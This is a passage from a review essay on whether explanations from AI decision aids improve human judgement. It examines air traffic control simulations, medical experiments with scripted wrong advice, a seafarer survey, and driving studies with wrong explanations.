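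If transparency lowered acceptance by improving understanding, ratings of understanding should have gone up, but transparency had no main effect on them either. In one Italian scenario, the controllers who preferred a different separation rated their understanding of the fully explained optimal advisory lower than the others did. Perhaps people who dislike an advisory are reluctant to agree with the questionnaire's statement that they "can understand why the system suggested that solution". Ratings were also often 5 or 6 out of 6 with the plain line, which left little room for improvement. Hiding the display and asking controllers what separation the advisory was meant to achieve would have been more informative.

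Even if the researchers' account of the MAHALO data is wrong, acceptance is still a poor basis for choosing between explanations. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of the project, shows this with a thought experiment about an aid that works badly. Showing controllers how such an aid arrives at its advisories should make them accept fewer advisories. A developer who chose the explanation with the highest acceptance would therefore pick the one that best hid the aid's faults.

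Average acceptance can also stay the same when an explanation is useful, so an experimenter who looks only at the average can miss the effect. Suppose a controller gets 20 advisories, 10 with a comfortable margin and 10 with a margin the controller considers too tight. Without an explanation, the controller cannot easily tell them apart and accepts 7 of each, or 14 in total. With the target separation on the screen, the controller accepts all 10 comfortable ones and 4 tight ones, which is again 14.

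Distinguishing advisories by personal preference is not the same as relying on them appropriately. A controller who widens a safe separation from 7 miles to 10 may only be making the flight longer. MAHALO included no deliberately unsafe advisories, so it could not show whether the text or the diagram helps controllers catch one.

The team may have data on whether the controllers even looked at the explanations. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* mentions that the researchers recorded eye movements in Sweden, but Westin and colleagues report no results from these recordings. If controllers responded before reading the text, we could learn little about its content from its lack of effect.

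### Personal advisories that did not fit the person

Conformance did have significant effects, but they differed between the sites. One measure was how far controllers moved the aircraft from the separation that the advisory aimed for. These are the averages for the first scenario, in nautical miles:

| | Personal advisories | Group advisories | Optimal advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
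| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

In Italy, the controllers changed the optimal advisories least and agreed with them most. In the first Swedish scenario, the controllers changed the personal advisories least, although the differences between individual pairs of models were not significant. In the second Swedish scenario, they clearly favoured both the personal and the group advisories over the optimal ones.

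The Italian result probably has more to do with how the researchers made the personal models than with conformance itself. They had planned to train a model on each controller's solutions, but 36 conflicts per person were too few. Instead, they constructed the models synthetically from consistent patterns in how each controller had solved the six repetitions of a scenario. A few controllers did the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much separation they left, so there was often no single personal solution to copy.

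The controllers' ratings support this explanation. In the first Italian scenario, they rated the optimal advisories as more similar to their own solutions than the supposedly personal ones. The personal advisories in that scenario were therefore a poor test of whether controllers like advisories that match their own approach.

The "optimal" advisory also differed between the two sites. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the run and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees, with a target separation of roughly 7 miles. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target separation of about 10.5 miles. The Italian controllers may have liked an early, gentle turn, and the Swedish controllers may have disliked a late turn that left more room than they thought necessary. The sites also differed in whether controllers could reject an advisory, so it would be unwise to attribute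 the results to nationality or training.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw a stronger conclusion from MAHALO and ARTIMATION, that the benefits were highest with high conformance and low transparency. For MAHALO, the claim about transparency relies on a trend that was not significant, and the claim about conformance does not fit the Italian results. The data better support one of their narrower guidelines, that target separation is a suitable preference to personalise. Controllers tended to respond well when an advisory left about as much space between aircraft as they would have, whichever model it came from.

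Personalisation also has drawbacks. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that an aid that imitates a controller may perform worse than one that looks for the best solution. According to CORDIS, an advisory can also steer people towards one way of solving a problem. MAHALO's advisories always moved a single aircraft, although some controllers would rather have turned both aircraft slightly. Controllers also have to compare the advisory with their own plan, a task they would not have without an aid.

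### ARTIMATION: experts choose the bare solution

Participants in ARTIMATION had more time to study the explanations than MAHALO's controllers, who saw them during a running simulation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe the ARTIMATION experiment in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. It had 21 participants. The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, while the body gives 11 experts and 10 students. The body is almost certainly right, because it breaks the participants down by sex and occupation and the results refer to 11 experts. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training. The students were about to start work in control centres.

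The aid used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best ones, and varies and combines them over many rounds. It scored each candidate on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the routes were, and how many turns the aircraft had to make. The participants saw the result in three forms:

- The bare solution showed the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
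- The heat map added the routes that the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red. This also showed how long a controller could wait before turning an aircraft.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, together with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then looked at one of the displays for up to a minute. They could move on after 30 seconds. Then they drew the solution they wanted and filled in a questionnaire. Their preferences and their ratings of how well they understood the aid's solution, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

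| | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who preferred it | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it for future use | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Understanding, experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Understanding, students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The differences in the experts' ratings were not significant, but when the researchers pooled the ratings from both groups and both questions on understanding, the bare solution scored significantly higher than the storyboard. People may have felt they understood a solution best without an explanation because a simple picture is easier to take in and experienced controllers can often work out why a turn would resolve a conflict.

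The experts said the bare solution was straightforward and let them decide faster. They also had doubts that none of the displays addressed. Some would have spread the burden over several flights, whereas the algorithm tended to move as few aircraft as possible, and they were unsure what it was trying to optimise. The heat map shows which routes are safe, but not why the algorithm preferred one safe route to another. A sentence such as "this solution moves the fewest aircraft" might have been more useful to these experts than a map of everything the algorithm had tried.

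The students found all three displays more acceptable than the experts did, and trusted the solutions more. Some liked the heat map because it left them room to work out their own solution. But Hurter and colleagues also report that when the aid's solution differed from a participant's, mostly students began to doubt their own. This openness could be a weakness, because a student who doubts a good plan after a bad advisory is over-relying on the aid. The same attitude would raise the aid's score on an acceptability questionnaire. It also makes students risky substitutes for professionals, and researchers who use students in place of reactor operators face the same problem.

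The published analysis concentrates on questionnaires, interviews and brain activity. The participants also drew the solutions they would use, so the researchers could have checked whether those solutions were safe and whether the explanations improved them.

### A lower workload on the brain recording

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) judge the heat map more favourably in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. Their participants were apparently the same 21 people, since the numbers, ages and sexes match. The researchers compared only the heat map and the bare solution, and estimated mental workload using scalp electrodes. Their index divides the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head, which increases with effort, by the strength of alpha waves farther back, which decreases with effort.

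The index was significantly lower with the heat map, for both experts and students. The effect was small. The heat map accounted for under 2% of the total variation in the index, and differences between individuals accounted for most of it. The lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to check, or that people saw a reassuring green area and stopped checking. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors, so they cannot tell whether the heat map helped anyone resolve a conflict.

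Cartocci and colleagues also report that people were more willing to use the aid with the heat map, whereas Hurter and colleagues found the bare solution significantly more acceptable. Both teams combined answers to the same two questionnaire items, one about wanting to use the tool later and one about liking its interface. Cartocci and colleagues used one scenario per display and Hurter and colleagues used two, but participants answered these questions after finishing with a display, so this difference is unlikely to explain the opposite results. The project has published its data, so someone should be able to find out which result is correct, but neither deserves much weight until that is done.

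The experts' brain activity did not match their stated preference either. Hurter and colleagues used another index from the same recordings, which supposedly reflects whether someone is drawn to something or wants to avoid it. Among the experts, this index was higher for the storyboard than for the bare solution, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been biased towards a familiar kind of display. That is possible, but what 11 people said about losing time is better evidence than a non-significant difference in an indirect measure.

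### TAPAS: trust through performance

TAPAS came closest to real working conditions. Valle, Lema and colleagues tested one aid for live conflicts and another for planning traffic a day ahead, with staff from the Spanish air navigation service ENAIRE. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* describes both tests but does not give the number of participants.

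The conflict aid ran alongside SACTA, Spain's operational air traffic control platform, and the researchers fed it recorded traffic for two high-altitude sectors near Madrid. A pseudo-pilot handled communication with the controller. The aid predicted conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and listed each one with the aircraft involved, the time remaining, the expected separation and a ranked set of possible instructions. It had no separate component for explaining its decisions, because the researchers thought controllers would have no time to consult one.

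The controllers understood the display quickly and wanted even less on it. They preferred to see only the best solution by default, with the option of looking up others. They also wanted to know when the aircraft could return to its planned route. Most thought further information would not have changed their understanding, since they could recognise a conflict from experience. However, they had no alternative display to compare with this one, so they were judging explanations they had not seen.

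Another reason to be careful when interpreting acceptance is that controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as these resolved the conflict. In a log of their decisions, such a case would look the same as one in which the controller found the advisory excellent.

In the planning exercise, the aid identified sectors where traffic would exceed capacity by too much, and delayed flights on the ground to prevent this. Here the researchers did explain the aid's decisions, by training a decision tree to imitate it and showing on a second screen which factors had counted for and against each delay. Users found the tool useful and the explanations appropriate, but thought that much of the detail, such as how the solution changed at each step of the calculation, belonged in training and certification. They would have preferred to see a solution's effect on each sector rather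 than on each flight.

The planners said they could let the system act by itself without many explanations if it proved effective. They already rely on CASA, a program that the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol uses to allocate delays. CASA is a black box to them, but they trust it because it solves the problem. Trusting a program for that reason is reasonable when its mistakes mostly waste time, but harder to justify for live conflicts, where a controller could see hundreds of good advisories before the first dangerous one.

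After the planning tests, SESAR JU, the partnership that funded the project, called explainability "a key element to develop trust in AI solutions" in an announcement. Valle and colleagues, writing after both exercises, conclude nearly the opposite: "rather than having explanations, the user needs to trust the system." They think trust comes mainly from using a system that works well, and that one bad failure can quickly destroy it. The controllers who watched the Bluebird agents also became more negative each time an agent repeated a mistake.

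In some TAPAS runs, the aid carried out its own solutions while the controller only monitored, and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves, which Valle and colleagues say they expected from well-trained controllers. The participants worried that after years of monitoring they would lose the skills needed to take over, which a three-day exercise cannot test.

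### What the simulators left out

The three simulations made different demands on the controller:

| | MAHALO | ARTIMATION | TAPAS, live conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | one two-aircraft conflict per run | one conflict at a time, after a video | recorded traffic in one sector |
| Contact with pilots | data link, no radio | none | pseudo-pilot |
| Time to study the display | until the controller responded | 30 to 60 seconds | while traffic kept moving |
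| Interruptions by researchers | pause for ratings after each response | questionnaire after each conflict | questionnaires and debriefings |

Some of these simplifications were deliberate. According to MAHALO, its simulator can also model wind and delays in pilots' responses, but the team left some of these features out to keep the experiment controlled. An omission may affect some findings but not others.

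MAHALO found no benefit from transparency, but there could well be one in busier traffic. Most ARTIMATION participants saw no use for an AI solution to a conflict between just two aircraft, because they could easily solve it themselves. A diagram of forbidden headings may add little with two aircraft but help a lot when five are converging. Adding radio would probably make the text explanation less useful, since it is hard to read a sentence while listening to a pilot. The pauses are less of a concern because they came after the controller had responded. However, controllers who know they will have to rate their understanding have a reason to study the display that they would not have at work. Without the ratings, they might ignore the explanations more often, which would shrink any effect, good or bad.

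The Italian controllers' preference for the optimal advisories could reverse if they had to instruct pilots by radio. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 4 miles in 30 seconds, so a pilot who mishears an instruction or answers late can use up much of the margin in an advisory that aims for 7 miles. Controllers would then have good reason to prefer more separation. The broader finding, that controllers respond better to advisories close to their usual separation, is less likely to reverse. It might weaken under heavy traffic because, according to Cocchioni and colleagues, controllers who are short of time generally welcome any workable solution.

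The experts in ARTIMATION would probably still prefer the bare solution in more realistic traffic. They complained that the explanations took too long, even though they had at least half a minute to look at each display, with no other aircraft to watch and no pilots to answer. Real traffic would make this problem worse. More practice could change their preference, because the bare solution resembled tools they already knew and they had only brief training with the other two displays. After a few weeks of practice, they might be able to read a heat map quickly.

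The students' openness to explanations is less certain to last under time pressure. They said that the heat map takes longer to analyse in complex conflicts, and they might well stop using it if they had 10 seconds instead of 60.

Cartocci and colleagues measured lower workload, but the heat map could also increase it. Participants warned that the map can cover important information on the radar screen. This matters little when there is only one conflict to think about, but a controller who has to search for aircraft underneath the colours would work harder.

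TAPAS found that controllers want little explanation during live conflicts. This is the most credible of the three projects' results on this point because TAPAS used moving traffic and a pseudo-pilot. The main thing TAPAS left out was the planner, a second controller who normally supports the one talking to the aircraft. A planner may ask why an aircraft is turning, and the controller would need a better answer than "the system suggested it". Working in a pair could therefore increase the demand for explanations, though perhaps a minute after the decision rather than before it.

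### Explanations before and after the decision

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about when they would want an explanation. Each interview lasted two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another, then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

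All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report, and seven wanted one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one for learning from the AI, and six for finding out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less likely to want an explanation when they agreed with the advisory. Most of these needs arise when the aircraft are already safely apart. The controllers were imagining the situation, so in the interviews they described what they expected to need, which may differ from what they would use.

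Cocchioni and colleagues recommend more transparency when the human's and the system's approaches differ, but they also recommend reserving it for tasks without tight time limits. These recommendations conflict when a controller disagrees with an advisory about two converging aircraft, because the controller has little time. The system could show a single fact that the controller can check immediately. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest the separation that the advisory aims for, which would be enough in urgent situations. The controller could ask for more when there is time.

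Cartocci and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations during live control. They argue that an elaborate display such as the heat map could suit controllers of high-altitude traffic, who have more time to think than tower controllers. But most of their experts had experience with high-altitude traffic and preferred the bare solution because it was faster.

People with more time do not necessarily want a detailed explanation, as the TAPAS planners showed. There was a similar result in ARTIMATION with another aid, which predicted delays to take-off times. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers compared three methods for showing how much each factor had contributed to a predicted delay. They preferred one method, but criticised all three for not making clear why the factors mattered to their work. In both cases, users had time to read the explanation, but it did not contain what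 they needed.

Training and debriefing look more promising. The ARTIMATION participants thought that the detailed displays could show trainees how different goals lead to different solutions, and help them learn how the aid works before they use a simpler display on duty. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a replay of conflicts that instructors and controllers can go through after an exercise to compare the agent's strategy with expert judgement. Two ARTIMATION participants warned against introducing such tools too early, because trainees might copy the aid's strategies before developing their own.

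So far, the case for training with explanations relies on what controllers and researchers expect. None of the three projects trained one group with explanations and another without, then compared how they later worked with the aid. In a fairly simple experiment, both groups would finish training and then work a busy simulated sector using the same display without explanations, with some wrong advisories included. If the explanations had taught the first group where the aid tends to fail, that group should reject more of the wrong advisories without rejecting more of the right ones.

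Valle and colleagues observed that once users understood the aid's approach, they hardly looked at its explanations again. The choice of training cases would therefore matter a great deal. Users who had only seen the aid handle ordinary traffic could understand how it usually works without knowing what it does when, for example, a thunderstorm closes half the sector.

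## Simulated tests in medicine, shipping and driving

Among the air traffic projects, only TAPAS deliberately made its aid fail, and the controllers noticed every malfunction. A wrong recommendation may be harder to notice when the aid seems to work normally. Medical researchers have studied this by scripting the aid's output, so they can choose which recommendations are wrong. Driving researchers have scripted wrong explanations. These experiments provide better evidence about reliance than acceptance ratings, but the results depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

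### Wrong advice in a medical emergency

When a badly injured child arrives at a trauma centre, the team leaders must quickly decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an aid for these two decisions with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems. They excluded one participant who had trouble viewing the study's videos, which left 34 people and 816 decisions.

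The participants worked online and alone through 12 video vignettes, short cases based on real patients. A voice reported the accident and the examination findings in about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish answering. They saw three versions:

- In three vignettes there was no AI support.
- In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, and highlighted abnormal values and changes over time.
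- In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment once the report had ended.

Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. The researchers warned participants that the aid could make mistakes but did not say how often.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no support, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two versions of the aid could also be due to chance. Neither version made participants faster or slower.

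The recommendations may not have produced all of this benefit, because participants often settled on an answer before any recommendation appeared. Of the answers settled on during the report, 64% were right in the vignettes with recommendations and 55% were right in those with information only, although the displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because the 64% leaves out wrong answers that participants later corrected. But participants made only 15 such corrections after a right recommendation, so chance or easier cases may also have contributed.

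The wrong recommendations affected 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, participants ended up right 36 times and wrong 34 times, and ran out of time once. The aid misled people in far fewer than half of these 71 decisions, because in 26 of the 34 wrong ones the participant had already chosen the wrong answer. Participants replaced a right answer with a wrong one only twice.

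Cases where participants initially disagreed with the aid give a fairer measure of reliance. When a right recommendation contradicted a participant's wrong answer, the participant changed it in 15 of 66 cases (23%). When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, the participant changed it in 2 of 31 cases (6%). Participants were more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, as one would hope, although 31 decisions are not many. The aid still achieved little once people had made up their minds, since they kept 51 of the 66 wrong answers after a right recommendation.

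The display of findings could serve as an explanation. In design-stage interviews, a physician said it let them "peek under the hood of the model". But nobody in the experiment saw recommendations without the display, so the results cannot show whether it helped participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Doctors also seemed to want different information after using the aid. Before designing it, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians. Seventeen wanted recommendations, and only three wanted information about how the model had been developed. After the experiment, some participants said they distrusted the recommendations because they did not know how the developers had trained the system. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations altogether. Although different people answered the two sets of questions, designing an explanation only from what users request in advance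 would be risky.

Some participants also worried that overriding the aid would cause legal trouble or distrust within the team. An online test in which each doctor works alone cannot show how much these worries affect decisions.

### Explained advice on treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for patients described on a computer. Each doctor worked through 16 cases and, depending on the case, saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list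 of the patient data that had influenced it most.

The AI suggestions shifted the prescribed fluid by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it, so the explanation did not increase their influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained suggestions no more closely than doctors who rated the explanations as useless.

The experiment had no agreed correct dose, so it could not show whether the explanation helped doctors follow good suggestions and reject bad ones.

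To study this, the same research group planted unsafe advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. There, 38 doctors each treated six patients. They prescribed doses, saw the aid's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

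The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using an AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have intervened. The 83% figure is a better measure of what the participants themselves did.

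Even 83% may be too optimistic for real wards. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses may have been easier to reject than subtler errors would be. The doctors were under no time pressure and had just written down their own doses, which they could compare with the aid's advice. A doctor who sees the advice before forming an opinion might miss more errors.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports gaze data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew only slightly more attention, averaging 94 fixations against 75, and the sample was too small to establish whether this difference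 was real.

The doctors probably recognised most of the unsafe doses from their own knowledge. But every doctor saw all four explanations with every recommendation, so we do not know how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without the explanations. We cannot tell from the doctors' ratings either. They rated the explanations fairly high on average, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each kind did not match how much they looked at it.

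The mock ward allowed a test that would be hard to include in a computer vignette. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the aid's advice. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but an explanation that works for a doctor alone may work less well when a colleague argues for the aid.

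### Errors from a real model

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a working model that made its own mistakes. To recommend a treatment, the model finds similar patients in hospital records and picks the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths among them. When the researchers checked it against the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors gave. This advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

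The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five specialists had rated every available treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it was among the treatments the specialists rated highest.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
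| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better than no advice. But doctors who saw a single, often poor recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, partly by adapting it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment next to it on the grid of options 38.8% of the time, against 25.5% for unaided doctors, though this increase was not quite significant. When it was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment much less often than unaided doctors did.

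An experiment that recorded only whether doctors accepted the advice would have counted these adapted treatments as rejections. The same problem can arise in air traffic control, where a controller may keep an advised turn but make it 10 degrees wider.

Some doctors were confused by conflicting options with similar predicted results, and many who saw treatments to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the formats with several options to leave doctors more room to reason. Developers should therefore not assume that showing more alternatives encourages better judgement. These doctors typically took under two minutes per case, however, and people with more time might make better use of the alternatives.

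### Ship's officers who kept to their plans

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), Jirak and colleagues surveyed seafarers online about an assistant that recommends how to avoid collisions. They simulated the encounters only with still images of electronic charts and ship-tracking displays. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

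Respondents imagined that they were the master of a ship, called to the bridge too late by the officer on duty. One scenario was an ordinary encounter with a clear rule to follow. The other was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. Respondents described what they would do, then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and scores for how important speed and rudder had been to that decision.

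They found the output easy to understand, with an average rating of just over 4 out of 5. But they mostly disagreed that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant, with a median answer of 2 out of 5.

The survey does not establish that the explanation was useless, or that experienced officers sensibly trusted their own judgement. The assistant was always right and the respondents' own decisions generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their plans and could have given the same answers whether the explanation was excellent or useless.

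The rating for understanding does not help much either. Respondents said the output was easy to understand, but they did not have to predict what the assistant would do if, for example, the fishing boat turned. Someone can easily read a score for the rudder's importance without knowing why the assistant plans to turn.

To separate the two interpretations, researchers would need officers and the assistant to disagree, with the officer right in some cases and the assistant right in others. They would also need a group that saw the assistant's decision without an explanation. The following made-up results show how often officers might change their plans:

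| | Officer wrong, assistant right | Officer right, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 20% |
| Explanation has no effect | 40% | 20% |
| Explanation only persuades | 60% | 40% |
| Explanation improves judgement | 60% | 5% |

If officers hardly ever changed their plans in either column, they would be ignoring the assistant. That would protect them from its errors, but they would also gain nothing from it when their own plans were wrong. The trauma experiment's figures of 23% and 6% fit into the same two columns, but they can't be compared with anything because no group saw only recommendations.

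Researchers should also record how long officers take to decide and how confident they are. An explanation that changes no decisions could still help officers confirm a good plan sooner, or do harm by making them more confident in a bad one. Several respondents hoped the assistant would give young officers confidence, while others feared those officers would stop learning to judge traffic themselves.

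A moving simulation would produce more disagreements, since officers make more mistakes when the situation keeps changing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) shows that maritime researchers already use full-bridge simulators to study trust and situational awareness, so this is feasible. Jirak and colleagues suggest short videos for future surveys because the still images may not have been realistic or engaging enough.

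### Good driving with wrong explanations

The trauma and intensive-care researchers planted errors in the advice. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, instead kept a self-driving car's behaviour the same and made its explanations wrong. They showed 232 people videos from a driving simulator, each 10 to 30 seconds long. A voice and a dashboard display explained what the car was doing and why. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the explanation came in three versions:

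- The accurate version said that the car was braking for a pedestrian.
- A version with the wrong reason said that it was braking for a cyclist.
- A version with the wrong action and reason said that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

Each participant saw all three versions of nine traffic situations. The researchers later removed three of their 27 situations because the car's driving had not been perfect. In the remaining ones, participants' average responses were as follows:

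| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving, since the car drove identically every time. But this reaction can be reasonable. For example, an explanation might misidentify a pedestrian as a cyclist. If the explanation is faithful, the car made the same mistake, and the next mistake of this kind might matter. If a separate program writes the explanations, the error reveals little about the driving, and taking control could be a mistake. A passenger cannot tell which is the case. Confidence fell further when the wrong explanation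 described an action that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. This is what one would expect if people treated the explanations as evidence about the car.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much occasional errors matter. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and participants saw the same scene repeatedly with different explanations, which made the errors easy to notice. They could also check an explanation by looking at the road, whereas a doctor cannot as easily check whether an aid's estimate of a patient's risk of dying is wrong. Participants were under 24 on average and were watching videos, so what they said about taking control may not match what they would do in a moving car.

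Kaufman and colleagues did not test the errors on real roads out of concern for participants' safety. They warn that if a car drives itself but sometimes needs a human to take over, a false report that it is merging could make someone grab the wheel when the car is already braking correctly.

A simulator with working controls would be a safe intermediate step. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to drive a racing car in a full-motion simulator with explanations from an AI coach. Researchers could use similar equipment to test whether wrong explanations lead people to take control at bad moments, which matters more for safety than how comfortable they feel.

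### What a script leaves out

The scripts differed mainly in which errors they contained:

| | Trauma vignettes | Mock intensive care | Ship survey | Driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers made wrong | recommendations | recommendations | nothing | explanations |
| How often | 3 in 12 | 2 in 6 | never | 2 in 3 |
| Kind of error | wrong choice in borderline cases | extreme doses | – | wrong reason, with or without wrong action |

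Scripts have clear advantages. Researchers know which advice is wrong, can show the same error to everyone, and can include enough errors to analyse.

But the researchers also decide how often the aid fails. A doctor who gets unsafe advice for two patients out of six has good reason to check every recommendation. After months of good advice, the same doctor might check less carefully. Researchers could at least give different groups different error rates and see whether people miss errors more often when errors are rarer, but none of these experiments did.

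The kind of error matters just as much. In the trauma experiment, participants who saw a right recommendation made the right decision in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for those who saw a wrong one. The wrong recommendations may not explain this difference, because the researchers put them only in borderline cases, which were harder anyway, and found no significant effect of whether a recommendation was correct. In the mock ward, by contrast, the researchers meant the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most doctors.

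Real errors may be concentrated in the cases where people are least able to catch them. The sepsis model gave its worst advice in complex cases, where unaided doctors also chose a suboptimal treatment more than half the time. A script that spread errors evenly over easy and difficult cases would make doctors look better at catching errors than they are.

Wrong explanations are also difficult to script realistically. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin doses but shuffled the explanations without telling the doctors, so patient data appeared with the wrong contributions to the dose. This is a good way to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. But experts had first checked that none of the shuffled items could be plausible even in a rare case, which probably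 made the errors easier to notice than a real model's errors.

When the advice is wrong, a script also determines whether the explanation could reveal the error. Suppose someone enters a patient's blood pressure as 55 instead of 95, and a real aid recommends far too much vasopressor. If its explanation lists the low blood pressure as the main reason, a doctor can look at the monitor and see the mistake. If the model has instead learned a wrong rule from its training data, its explanation might look normal. The researchers wrote both the unsafe advice and the explanations used in the mock ward, so the experiment could not show how often a real aid's explanations would help reveal an error.

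Developers could find out by collecting a model's actual mistakes and the explanations it generated for them, then replaying both in a simulator. They would still have to choose how often the mistakes appear, but would no longer have to invent them.

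## Studies that compare simple tests with realistic ones

Researchers can measure how much a simplified test distorts a result by running the same comparison in both a simple and a more realistic form. Few have done this for AI explanations, and the clearest example uses photographs of food. A longer series of comparisons from the nuclear industry covers students, operators and simulators of different complexity, but it does not test explanations.

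### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI. For each meal, the AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four other plates that the AI considered similar or listed the main ingredients that it had recognised.

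In the prediction experiment, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content of each meal and asked what the AI would answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations got example plates for half of the meals and ingredients for the other half.

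| | Prediction task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed example plates | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that showed example plates more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with example plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

An answer in the prediction task is correct if it matches the AI's answer, while an answer in the decision task is correct if it is true of the meal.

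People's preferences reversed between the tasks. The researchers asked participants in the prediction task which AI they would want if they had to judge the fat content themselves, and most chose the one that showed example plates. Most participants who did judge the fat content themselves preferred the one that showed ingredients.

The prediction task did not reveal an important difference between the two explanations, although performance did not reverse. The explanations tied at 64% correct overall in that task. In the decision task, people accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw ingredients and only 37% when they saw example plates.

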